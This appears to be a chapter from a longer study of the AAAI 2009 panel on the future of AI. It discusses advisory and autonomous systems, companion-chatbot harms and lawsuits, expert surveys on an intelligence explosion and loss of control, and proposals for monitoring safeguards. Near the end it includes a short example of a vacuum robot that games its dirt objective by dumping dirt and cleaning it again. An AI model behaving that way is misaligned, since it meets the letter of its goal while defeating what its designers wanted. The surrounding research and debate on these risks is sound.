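The interim report mentions machines that make high-stakes decisions and machines that advise on them in the same phrase. A machine's advice has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas a machine that makes decisions will go ahead unless somebody stops it. Campbell's examples from 2009 were machines that advise, such as a system that alerts lifeguards when a swimmer seems to be drowning. The panel expected machines to soon have a much greater ability to make and carry out decisions themselves, though only within narrow areas of expertise.

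The distinction affects who is to blame, since a person who could have refused bad advice may share responsibility for the result. But she can refuse only if she has enough time and information and is free to do so. A lifeguard who gets an alarm can look at the pool, but the doctor in the example cannot see why the program recommends a high dose. If she overrules it and the patient has a stroke, she will have to explain why she ignored a program that is usually right. The program may therefore come close to deciding the dose, even though it officially only advises her.

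Weapons were the group's other example. According to The New York Times, the researchers at Asilomar agreed that robots able to kill autonomously were "either already here or will be soon". The chairs were more cautious in the interim report, writing that machines "might one-day" carry out targeting or advise on it. The newspaper's version was closer to the facts, since the US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find and shoot at an incoming missile without a human order for each shot. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz wrote that weapons had used AI for decades, both to advise commanders and to act with varying degrees of autonomy. It was harder to say how far such autonomy would spread from weapons that target missiles to weapons that target people.

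Yet the most disputed case of 2026 involved a system that officially left the decision to people. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February, American forces used Maven, an AI targeting system made by the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

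Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI for the strike. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Next Web reported his remarks in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

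These accounts could all be true. Software can work as intended but use information that is years out of date, and an officer can approve the result because the system is usually right. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target, which is little time to check whether a building has become a school. They would have made the final decision, but based it almost entirely on what the system showed them.

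The Asilomar group's worry about robots that kill on their own may still prove correct. But judging by the evidence as of 2026, machines that only give advice, which the chairs also mentioned, deserved at least as much attention.

The law offers little here, because the EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems and American law bars most negligence claims against the government over combat. In 2014, Horvitz asked what new conventions might govern autonomous decisions in war. After talks between the American and Chinese presidents in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. A written rule would still have to specify how much involvement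 is enough, since an officer who approves a target every few minutes is involved but may have little real control.

### The sympathetic interviewer

Horvitz had some experience with the group's remaining subject, machines that show feelings. In 2009 he demonstrated a system he had designed to ask patients aloud about their symptoms. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." The New York Times reported that a physician told him afterwards it was wonderful that the system responded to emotion, adding, "That's a great idea. I have no time for that."

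This is a good argument for such machines. If doctors have no time to be kind, kind words from a machine may be better than none, and a mother who feels at ease may describe the symptoms more fully. But a hospital that finds the machine good enough has less reason to give its doctors time to be kind.

The chairs wondered what would follow if machines appeared "to care and nurture" without having such feelings. One answer is that the display deceives people, even if the mother knows she is talking to a computer. When a person says "sorry to hear that", it suggests that they have some concern for the child and may act on it, for instance by chasing up a late test result. People respond to such signals largely out of habit. If the mother trusts the machine more because of them, she is relying on a concern that doesn't exist. The company may also benefit from her mistake, because a user who feels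 cared for is likely to stay longer and reveal more.

On the other hand, people often get real comfort from things they know to be artificial. Films move audiences who know the actors are pretending. A tired nurse who says she is sorry mostly out of politeness may still make a patient feel better. If the mother knows what the machine is and finds it helpful, it is hard to say how she has been deceived.

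Knowing that the sympathy is artificial probably protects a mother who spends five minutes answering questions about one illness, but it may not keep protecting a lonely 15-year-old who talks to the same chatbot every night for a year. Horvitz suggested in 2014 that psychologists could study such attachments before the machines existed, through experiments in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Companies have since released chatbots very widely, so researchers can now study actual users.

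### Companion chatbots

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have a strong in-person friendship.

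In most countries, users were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of Australian users rated it highly, but only 12% of Polish users did. This gives some support to the view that users understand what chatbots offer, since people who can compare a chatbot with a close human friend and find it middling seem to have few illusions about it. But a person can find a chatbot mediocre company and still believe that it cares about her.

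Those who used AI as a friend were also lonelier. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. If loneliness had led them to AI, that would fit the physician's remark, since the chatbot would be providing company that other people had not. An effect of AI on their social lives would be a strong reason to worry even about users who are not deceived.

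Another survey, by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, covered 11 countries. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that most respondents with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. That need not involve deception either, since a teenager may confide in software because it is not a person who might be shocked or tell her parents. But she may be taking her most serious problems to it.

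Survey averages can hide severe harm to a few people, and the lawsuits concern such people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the company declared bankruptcy that October, after several suits over the deaths of minors and trouble earning enough revenue. People with a right to compensation from the company may therefore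 not be paid in full.

OpenAI faces a larger number of suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight that state attorneys general filed in one day. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the filings are weaker evidence than eight independent suits would be. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more, including one alleging that OpenAI's negligence caused the death of a 15-year-old. In November a North Carolina couple's case against Google reached federal court. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports their allegation that Google's Gemini chatbot, on a school-issued laptop, drew their 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession. An argument about informed users hardly applies to a child whose school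 gave her the product.

Two suits by adults test that argument more directly. In one, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In the other, a Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He says he put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The chatbot he describes resembles the panel's medical adviser and its caring machine combined.

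Both men presumably knew they were using software. If their allegations are true, that knowledge did not protect them, and a reminder would probably not have helped. But the allegations do not show that simulated care is wrong in itself. A chatbot can endorse a delusion or give bad medical advice in a cold tone, and a court could hold OpenAI liable for missing safeguards without considering whether the chatbot's warmth was deceptive.

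Legislators have concentrated on disclosure. Horvitz asked in 2014 whether a system that sounds like a person on the telephone should have to identify itself as automated. The EU has required companies to disclose AI interactions since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A California law in force since January requires companion services to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It also requires them to remind known minors of this at least every three hours. Europe's new product liability rules add a right to compensation for medically recognised psychological injuries caused by defective products. None of these rules would stop a company from selling a lonely adult a chatbot that says it has missed her.

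## How much the report shows about expert opinion

The public learned the findings of all three focus groups from the same few pages by Horvitz and Selman. Those pages are the usual evidence for what leading AI researchers believed in 2009, but they are weaker evidence than the quality of the panel's members suggests.

### Four ways to report what a group thinks

A group can make its opinion public in several ways, and a reader can learn different things from each.

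| Form | What the members do | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Say yes or no to a fixed proposal | How many were on each side |
| Consensus statement | All agree to the same text | What everyone was willing to accept |
| Survey | Answer the same questions separately | How far opinions varied |
| Chairs' summary | Talk, after which the chairs write an account | What the chairs took the discussion to amount to |

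The interim report is a summary attributed in its subtitle to the panel's chairs, and only their names are on it. It has no vote count, no signatures from the other 23 members and no set of questions that everyone answered. The chairs indicated how much support a view had only through phrases such as "some panelists" and "a shared sense".

It is unclear how many people supported each statement. The paragraph on the intelligence explosion comes under the heading of McAllester's focus group. In that section, the chairs attribute a general scepticism to "the panel of experts" but the advice on outreach to "the group". AAAI's page names each group's chair but not its other members. If the three groups were about the same size, this advice to reassure the public came from eight or nine people.

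Even if all 25 members agreed with it, the phrase "overall skepticism" could describe very different panels. Suppose each member had estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion this century. The average would be 20% if all 25 said 20%, or if 20 members said 2.5% and five said 90%. The chairs could honestly report overall skepticism in either case. But every member of the first panel would take the possibility fairly seriously, while the second would have a minority who were almost sure of it and whose reasons would be important to know.

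The chairs gave no figures, so nobody can tell which imaginary panel was more like the real one. Colleagues could ask, but McAllester's group also wanted to reassure the public, who would have had to take the message on trust until somebody explained it. The group did intend to share its reasons.

### What members said for themselves

Someone later wrote to McAllester to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing them. He replied that many people had supported the wording in the report. He did not say whether he supported it himself, and he gave no reasons for it. Instead, he wrote that he thought nobody should rule out an "AI chain reaction" within a few decades, and that he was doing all he could to bring one about.

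McAllester already held much the same view before the interim report came out. *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post of 31 July by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes a conversation in which McAllester predicted two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", meaning that people can easily converse with computers. People would notice this when automated help systems became genuinely helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second was the chain reaction, in which a computer turns itself into a better one, which then does the same. McAllester would not commit to a date for the singularity, but he thought it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually.

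Good started with a machine that already surpassed everyone, whereas McAllester thought machines would need the chain reaction just to match people. The chairs' loose definition of an intelligence explosion fits McAllester's version better than Good's, and McAllester may well have supplied it.

McAllester could consistently have agreed that a catastrophe was unlikely, since someone trying to start a chain reaction presumably doesn't expect it to end badly. But he chaired the group assigned to assess the idea of an intelligence explosion, and he can't have shared the "overall skepticism" about the explosion itself, except perhaps about how soon it would come.

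In 2011, Horvitz discussed virtual receptionists on NPR, the American public radio network. He doubted that such a program could ever lead to something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to expecting a kite to evolve into a Boeing 747 on its own. But he did not think the singularity was ridiculous. He said that there had been a mix of views and that he had "mixed feelings" himself.

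Horvitz's comparison doesn't rule out a receptionist program leading, through engineering, to something much more powerful. The Wright brothers tested their method of steering on a kite in 1899, and seventy years of engineering led from kites to the 747. Horvitz's qualifier "on its own" holds only as long as the machines take no part in the engineering.

Tom Mitchell told The New York Times that the meeting had changed his thinking. He said he now wanted to speak out, above all about personal data, but he did not say that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions seemed more accurate to him than before.

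The same article gives the best idea of what the members doubted. They generally discounted "highly centralized superintelligences" and the idea that intelligence might arise by itself from the internet. They also agreed that HAL, the computer that takes over the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off. A person could accept all of this and still expect McAllester's chain reaction, which somebody would start on purpose and which could run in many places at once.

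Selman later recalled a general sentiment that developments needed careful study, but with "no high urgency for immediate action". This is a judgement about timing, so someone who thought an intelligence explosion quite likely in fifty years could have agreed with it.

These few members sound less sure than the advice to the public. The others may have been more sceptical, as some AI researchers outside the panel were. In the early 2010s, a blogger emailed AI researchers to ask how likely a human-level machine was to improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence in under five years. Tim Finin of the University of Maryland, who had not been on the panel, put the chance at 1%. Pat Hayes, a well-known theorist of knowledge representation who had not been on it either, put the chance at zero and called the danger of human extinction ludicrous.

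### Objections and replies

When members of an online forum about AI risk came across the interim report, one of them looked for anything the panel had published to justify its position and found nothing, which remains a fair complaint.

Another forum member suspected that experts dismissed self-improving AI because they did not know the mathematical theory of ideal agents. An example is AIXI, Hutter's formula for a machine that would learn and act as well as possible in any computable world. This critic also wanted to know what sort of machine the panelists had pictured, and whether it could carry out a plan as abstract as building another AI to act on its behalf. Anyone who gives a low estimate should be able to answer that. The point about AIXI is weaker because the formula requires unlimited computing power. An expert could know it well and still think that nobody was close to using it.

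Critics also objected to who was on the panel. In 2009 the main organisations arguing that advanced AI could be dangerous were the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A separate community held its own conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. AAAI's list of panel members included nobody from these three groups. The panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the people developing the argument were not there to answer objections.

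McAllester's own account suggests that he was trying to build general AI, and he chaired the group most relevant to this question. The complaint therefore goes too far if it means that nobody on the panel was trying to do so.

A more serious objection is that people who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) mentions a long study of political experts whose predictions were worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Grace and colleagues thought AI might be even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs, although long-term progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular. One of the researchers the blogger had written to supported asking for probabilities, but only from people well informed about the subject, and admitted not being one of them.

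Selman's slides give a good example of an advance in the panel's own field that people had not anticipated. The essentials of neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, had existed since the mid-1980s, but the networks began to work very well only once researchers had far more data and several orders of magnitude more computing power. Selman noted that many AI researchers had moved away from neural networks. Their success was probably the most important development in AI in the years just after the panel met, when the profession's leaders were mostly focused on other approaches.

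Their reluctance to speculate fits the history of AI, which had gone through several "winters", when funding and respect disappeared after researchers had promised too much. According to a later panel's report, *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, the field learned to avoid speculating about the future and left that to others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If so, the 2008–2009 panel's members had little practice at the task Horvitz gave them. They also had a professional reason to distrust large predictions, however good the arguments were.

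In his 2012 commentary on the reprint of AAAI's interim report, Itamar Arel said he thought the panel's position reflected disappointment over the lack of a breakthrough, without which people were bound to see AI narrowly. He thought a breakthrough might well come fairly soon, probably with inspiration from neuroscience. He therefore argued that researchers should ask how long people would be able to control the resulting machines and how the machines would behave towards them, and he warned that dismissing these scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

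Arel gave little evidence that a breakthrough was near, but one of his examples was deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He called it a niche, but it took over the field within a few years. His explanation was less accurate than his choice of example, since according to Selman, deep learning succeeded mostly because of old ideas, faster computers and more data.

The panel had a good answer to some of this, because its members used the methods of 2009 daily and knew how they failed. People like Mitchell, Dietterich and Ng were as well placed as anyone to judge how far the programs of the time were from doing AI research. On the critics' side, Good's argument rests on several premises that nobody had tested, and neither he nor Arel described a machine that could begin the process.

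This argument supports a more modest message than the one McAllester's group wanted to send. If nobody has shown either how an intelligence explosion would start or that it can't, scientists can tell the public that they see no sign of one, but that doesn't settle whether one is improbable. The difference hardly mattered for the first few years after 2009, because no system that existed then was going to start redesigning itself. But the panel was considering the long term, and knowledge of current methods is a much poorer guide to that.

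### Surveys of AI researchers since 2009

Expert elicitation, which collects specialists' judgements by a fixed method, lets readers see the question and the spread of answers, which the panel's report does not. Choosing which experts to ask remains a problem.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported an early survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in March 2009, within weeks of the Asilomar meeting. The survey's method came partly from a study of how climate scientists judge the effect of particles in the air. Most respondents expected human-level AI within decades, but they disagreed strongly about when it would arrive and about the order in which AI would reach various milestones.

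Most people who go to a conference on building general AI believe it can be built, so this sample was as skewed as the panel, but in the opposite direction. In the same season, one group of AI researchers wanted to steer the public away from radical outcomes, and another thought human-level AI might be only decades away.

In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, polled a group much more like it. He wrote to 193 Fellows of AAAI, an honour the association gives to distinguished researchers, and 80 replied. He asked when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody chose the next ten years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

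Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review under a headline denying that experts thought superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. A Fellow who expected it in 2045 and was terrified of it would have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in 2500 and looked forward to it.

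Another survey from that spring supports them. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, including Dafoe, wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21%) replied. On average they gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most would presumably have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. But the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

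The panel's "low likelihood" could easily mean 5%. Researchers in 2016 who gave that estimate could have signed both the interim report and a warning without changing their minds.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, conducted in the autumn of 2023. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, had published at six leading venues. The questions about an intelligence explosion show how much the wording matters. For each, respondents were to assume that machines already did every task better and more cheaply than people.

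| Question, put to about 300 people each | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Is it broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years? | 41–60% |
| Will global technological progress be dramatically faster after two years? | 20% |
| Will AI be vastly better than people at every profession after two years? | 10% |
| Will AI be vastly better than people at every profession after thirty years? | 60% |

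A chair summarising these answers could report overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion based on the third row, or an even split based on the first. The panel's chairs did not publish the question their members discussed, and some members thought the term "intelligence explosion" still needed a definition.

Answers on catastrophe were lopsided, like those of the second imaginary panel. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, but the average was 16% because a minority gave very high figures. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. Different people answered the two questions, but the narrower one should still have had the lower median. Yet 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future risks were due largely or almost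 entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The panel had a similar opinion of the public, and people can evidently hold that opinion without believing that the risk is negligible.

These surveys are also evidence that AI researchers forecast badly. In 2023, half of the respondents gave a year for a fixed probability, and the other half gave a probability for a fixed year. The first half expected machines to surpass people at every task in 17 years, and the second half in 34. The forecast date was 2047 for surpassing people at every task but 2116 for automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier.

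Some of the forecasts can now be checked. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so about three years early. Those surveyed in 2023 expected it to take 19 years, until 2042, before AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. The research work that AI was doing at Anthropic by August 2026 is a different task, but it is hard to reconcile with that forecast. The errors tend to be predictions that progress would come later than it did, and an error of that kind would have made the panel less worried than it should have been.

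AAAI returned to the subject with the panel that wrote about the AI winters. Francesca Rossi, then the association's president, chaired it and chose its 24 other members. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online, with a full day together in January. Seven of the 25 had sat on the earlier panel: Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Tambe. Russell was also a member, so this time the panel included one of the people most worried about losing control of AI.

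AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) covers 17 topics in separate chapters, which list their chairs and references. Its panel kept its own opinions separate from the results of a survey of the AAAI community, which 475 people answered. A reader can therefore disagree with a particular chapter and see who was responsible for it, which was not possible with the interim report.

The survey's result on AGI attracted the most attention. Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The article contrasted this with predictions by company chiefs, including Amodei's that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, and treated the survey result as the view of most academics in the field.

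The survey doesn't fully support that conclusion. About a fifth of the respondents were students, and people chose which topics to answer questions on. Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety match whole numbers of people out of 160, about a third of all respondents. The question also covered only scaling up current methods, meaning those of early 2025 at the latest. Someone who expected a new method to produce AGI within five years could truthfully answer that scaling up the current ones would not.

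The next table compares the surveys with the 2009 panel.

| Source and date of answers | Who took part | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | 25 invited researchers | Intelligence explosion, loss of control | "Overall skepticism", no figures |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Date of human-level AI | Most expected it within decades |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI Fellows | Date of superintelligence | 92.5% chose more than 25 years or never |
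| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine learning authors | AI vastly better than people within two years of surpassing them at every task | Median chance 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI authors, about half of them for this question | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | Median chance 5%, average 16% |
| AAAI survey, 2024–25 | 475 people, not all for this question | Reaching AGI by scaling up current approaches | About three-quarters thought it unlikely |

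*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that the AAAI survey also asked about aims, and that 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% gave priority to pursuing AGI directly. McAllester, who was trying his hardest to start a chain reaction in the years after Asilomar, would probably have been among the 23%.

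## How the report was cited by sceptics and by those who worried

Some writers have cited the panel as an early effort to make AI safe, and others as an example of scientists refusing to see a danger. Both can quote AAAI's interim report accurately, because it contains support for each view within a few sentences. The chairs first reported the panel's doubt about an intelligence explosion and loss of control. The next three sentences, starting with "Nevertheless", recommend research, and the report then advises reassuring the public.

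Quoting only the report's doubts makes the panel look dismissive, while quoting only its passages on research makes the panel look like the beginning of AI safety as a field. The first account to reach a large audience used none of these passages because the chairs had not yet published them.

### The newspaper's version

The New York Times ran Markoff's article on 25 July 2009 under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". A picture of a robot plugging itself in was captioned "Servant now, master later?" Markoff described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, and wrote that they were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. He did not mention until the sixth paragraph that the same scientists generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences.

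Markoff reported that the members worried about lost jobs, criminals with AI tools, robots that kill, and machines that imitate people. But none of these requires a machine cleverer than a person. The headline attached the scientists' real worries to a prospect they mostly doubted. Times Online soon went further and said they feared a revolt by killer robots.

The press was not solely responsible for this. Horvitz, the panel's organiser, had told Markoff that the panel wanted to guide research away from a technological catastrophe. In a comment on a blog post, *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), Markoff explained that he had also learned about Good's idea, which gives the article much of its drama, from interviewing Horvitz. Markoff was also writing before the chairs had published any conclusions. When they did so in August, they described the scientists' attitude as "comfort". AAAI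 lists the newspaper article, with its emphasis on worry, as coverage of the panel just below the chairs' report.

The blogger had read the article on the day it appeared, concluded that the meeting was about near-term issues, and thought it didn't sound terribly interesting. Two weeks later the blogger found Horvitz's brief on AAAI's site and added, "They're taking this seriously. I'm impressed." The first impression was closer to what the panel had concluded. The brief lists questions Horvitz wanted the members to consider, and he seems to show much more worry in them than the members did in their answers. Wallach and Allen had sent their own readers to a description of the panel's goals on 28 July. Until the chairs' report came out, people who looked beyond the newspaper could learn the panel's goals but not its conclusions. Another comment under the post announced the chairs' summary,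 but the blogger never added an update.

Wikipedia's editors have also relied on the newspaper article, though by late 2026 their wording differed somewhat from it. Their entry on the technological singularity gives the meeting's goal as discussing what might follow if robots became self-sufficient and made their own decisions. According to their entry on machine ethics, the experts noted that some machines could already find power for themselves and choose their own targets. Neither passage mentions the panel's doubt about an intelligence explosion or its wish for more research.

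Markoff had been more careful. He used the robot that finds an electrical outlet as his own opening example and did not present it as a finding of the panel. Another was the Predator drone, which he said people still controlled remotely, though he reported the researchers' view that autonomous killing robots were here or would be soon. He also reported that HAL was a long way off. The encyclopedia turned this into a judgement that machine self-awareness was unlikely, which is a different claim because something can be both distant and likely, and a computer could take over a spaceship without being aware of anything.

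The panel probably appears a second time in the entry on machine ethics. In a passage about military robots, the editors write that AAAI's president has commissioned a study "of this issue". If they mean Horvitz's panel, they are wrong to describe it as a study of armed robots, since the interim report mentions the targeting of weapons in only part of one sentence.

### Vinge's friendly reply

The interim report reached more specialised readers in 2012, when the editors of a collection on the singularity reprinted it with a critical commentary by Arel and a friendly one by Vinge. Vinge's response is a little surprising, since the panel had doubted the idea he was best known for.

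Vinge especially agreed that better tools for collaboration are important, and that AI research is only part of a very large human undertaking, because demand for progress in computing, communication and automation comes from almost every direction. The chairs had begun with a similar point, placing AI at the front of a larger computational revolution to explain their optimism. It also fits Vinge's argument, because if demand is that widespread, a few disappointing decades in AI laboratories are less reason to expect the whole process to stall.

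Vinge discussed the Singularity as something that more and more people would work on, "mostly for happy reasons", and did not mention the doubt about a "coming singularity". He thought it very different from climate change, because avoiding disaster was only part of the subject and so many people would be taking part that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" for help. McAllester's group had also wanted people to be less alarmed, but because it thought the radical outcomes were unlikely, a reason Vinge could not accept.

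His selection was fair. He said he was listing points of agreement, and the same chapter included the whole text, so readers could easily see that he had left out the sentence about his own idea.

### From the panel to the One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz was also selective in his 2014 memo. He wrote that the members had "overall expressed optimism" about the value of AI to people and society, and that each group had identified concerns and subjects for further study. Both statements are accurate, but he left out the members' overall scepticism and their advice to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely.

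Horvitz gave no reason for the omission. The memo was a plan for a hundred years of study, with loss of control as one of the topics, and it would have been awkward to begin by saying that experts had already found this improbable. He may also have thought that the sentence had never represented the members very well, since he later described their views as mixed. Elsewhere in the memo, he cited the panel for its work on liability, criminal AI and formal versions of Asimov's Laws. His language on criminal AI was stronger than in 2009, when the chairs had written that such efforts were not difficult to imagine. In 2014 he wrote that the study had "warned of" them.

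The memo is also the best account of how the One Hundred Year Study began. The panel had received many positive responses, and Horvitz wanted a programme that could look far ahead and build on its own earlier work. He decided a university would be the most stable host, approached colleagues at Stanford early in 2014, and had their agreement by June. He valued Stanford's strength in computer science as well as its programmes in law, ethics, medicine, psychology and neuroscience.

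The plan corrected several weaknesses of the 2009 panel, though Horvitz may not have seen them as weaknesses. A standing committee with rotating membership would recruit each study panel, which would work for about a year and present its report in public. Stanford would keep an open digital archive of reports, deliberations and related material, so later readers could see whether experts' views changed and why. Nobody can now trace how the 2009 panel's members arrived at their scepticism, because the panel left no such record.

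Hospitals and transport systems were slow to adopt AI that already worked, and Horvitz thought this delay was wasting money and causing deaths. He expected such missed opportunities to "continue to outweigh concerns that some have voiced" about AI. This resembles the panel's reassurance but is a different claim, since delay can do more harm than most uses of AI even if a catastrophe is quite possible.

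The comparison depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe might be. Suppose that slow adoption leads to 100,000 deaths a year, and that an uncontrolled AI system would kill a billion people. A 1% chance of the second event amounts to ten million expected deaths, as many as a hundred years of delay. Horvitz's judgement is easy to defend for the medical software of 2014, but much harder to defend for a system that might escape human control. A person could consistently want hospitals to adopt AI faster and the developers of the most powerful models to slow down.

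### Selman and the change five years later

Selman's slides are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The slides are undated, but he described a change "5 years later", which suggests about 2014. He wrote that the panel generally believed in careful study but felt little urgency, and that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds.

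Selman thought the main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work. For over fifty years, researchers had built programs that could search, plan and reason, assuming that something else would tell the programs what was around them, but usually nothing could. His example was the 2005 Stanford car, built by panel member Sebastian Thrun's team, which he said drove around "blind". Once computers began to recognise images and speech, researchers could connect decades of older techniques to the real world, which made them more useful. Selman added that companies such as Google and Facebook were now investing on a scale the field had never seen.

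This is a good explanation of why someone might expect faster progress in 2014 than in 2009. One of the puzzles Selman thought remained, which he credited to panel member Oren Etzioni, was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Anyone who knows what Styrofoam is can tell that "it" means the table, but computers of the time had great trouble doing so. Language models now handle such sentences easily.

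Selman's recollection is milder than the report he signed. In 2009 the chairs wrote of a "low likelihood" of radical outcomes, whereas he remembered "no high urgency". If the panel had judged only the timing, faster progress would be a good reason to revise that judgement. But if members thought an intelligence explosion was improbable however good machines became, better machine vision should have changed their minds much less.

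So the slides may make the change of sentiment look simpler than it was. But Selman took part in the discussions, and "no high urgency" may be closer to what most members meant. The phrase "low likelihood" comes from advice about what to tell outsiders, and people often speak more firmly to outsiders than among themselves.

More researchers had come to think human-level AI was approaching, but Selman found no agreement among them about what to do next. He favoured built-in safeguards, which could be constraints that a system was proven to obey or separate AI modules that monitored it as it ran. The first is very close to the verification research the panel had wanted, and OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 is a version of the second. The panel's research advice was still useful after many researchers no longer felt comfortable.

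### The panel as a forerunner of AI safety

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter gathered more than 8,000 signatures. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave examples of the research the signatories wanted. They wrote that the aim of maximising AI's benefit to society had motivated the 2008–2009 panel, among other projects, and called their document a "natural continuation" of these efforts. They also listed the panel among projects on the professional ethics of computer scientists.

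The claim is mostly fair. Both agendas include privacy, liability, autonomous weapons, verification and the handover of control between people and machines. Russell and colleagues quoted the warning by Weld and Etzioni that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Their list starts with the economic effects of AI, including unemployment, which the chairs had left out of the interim report.

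Russell and colleagues took the panel's request for verification much further by dividing the problem into four parts. Verification concerns whether engineers built the system right, and validity concerns whether they built the right system. Their example was a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will do best by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Engineers could prove that this robot follows its instructions perfectly, but the floor would still be dirty. Security concerns tampering, and control concerns whether anyone can correct the system after it starts to run. In 2009 the chairs had mentioned verification, security and control, but had not raised validity as a separate question.

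The greatest difference is in the argument for long-term research. Russell and colleagues thought that a modest investment, which they compared to home insurance, was justified if there was a "non-negligible" chance of building machines that surpass people at most intellectual tasks. They said few researchers would claim with great confidence that the chance was negligible, given the record of such predictions. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of the time, called atomic energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge", six years before a probe flew past Venus.

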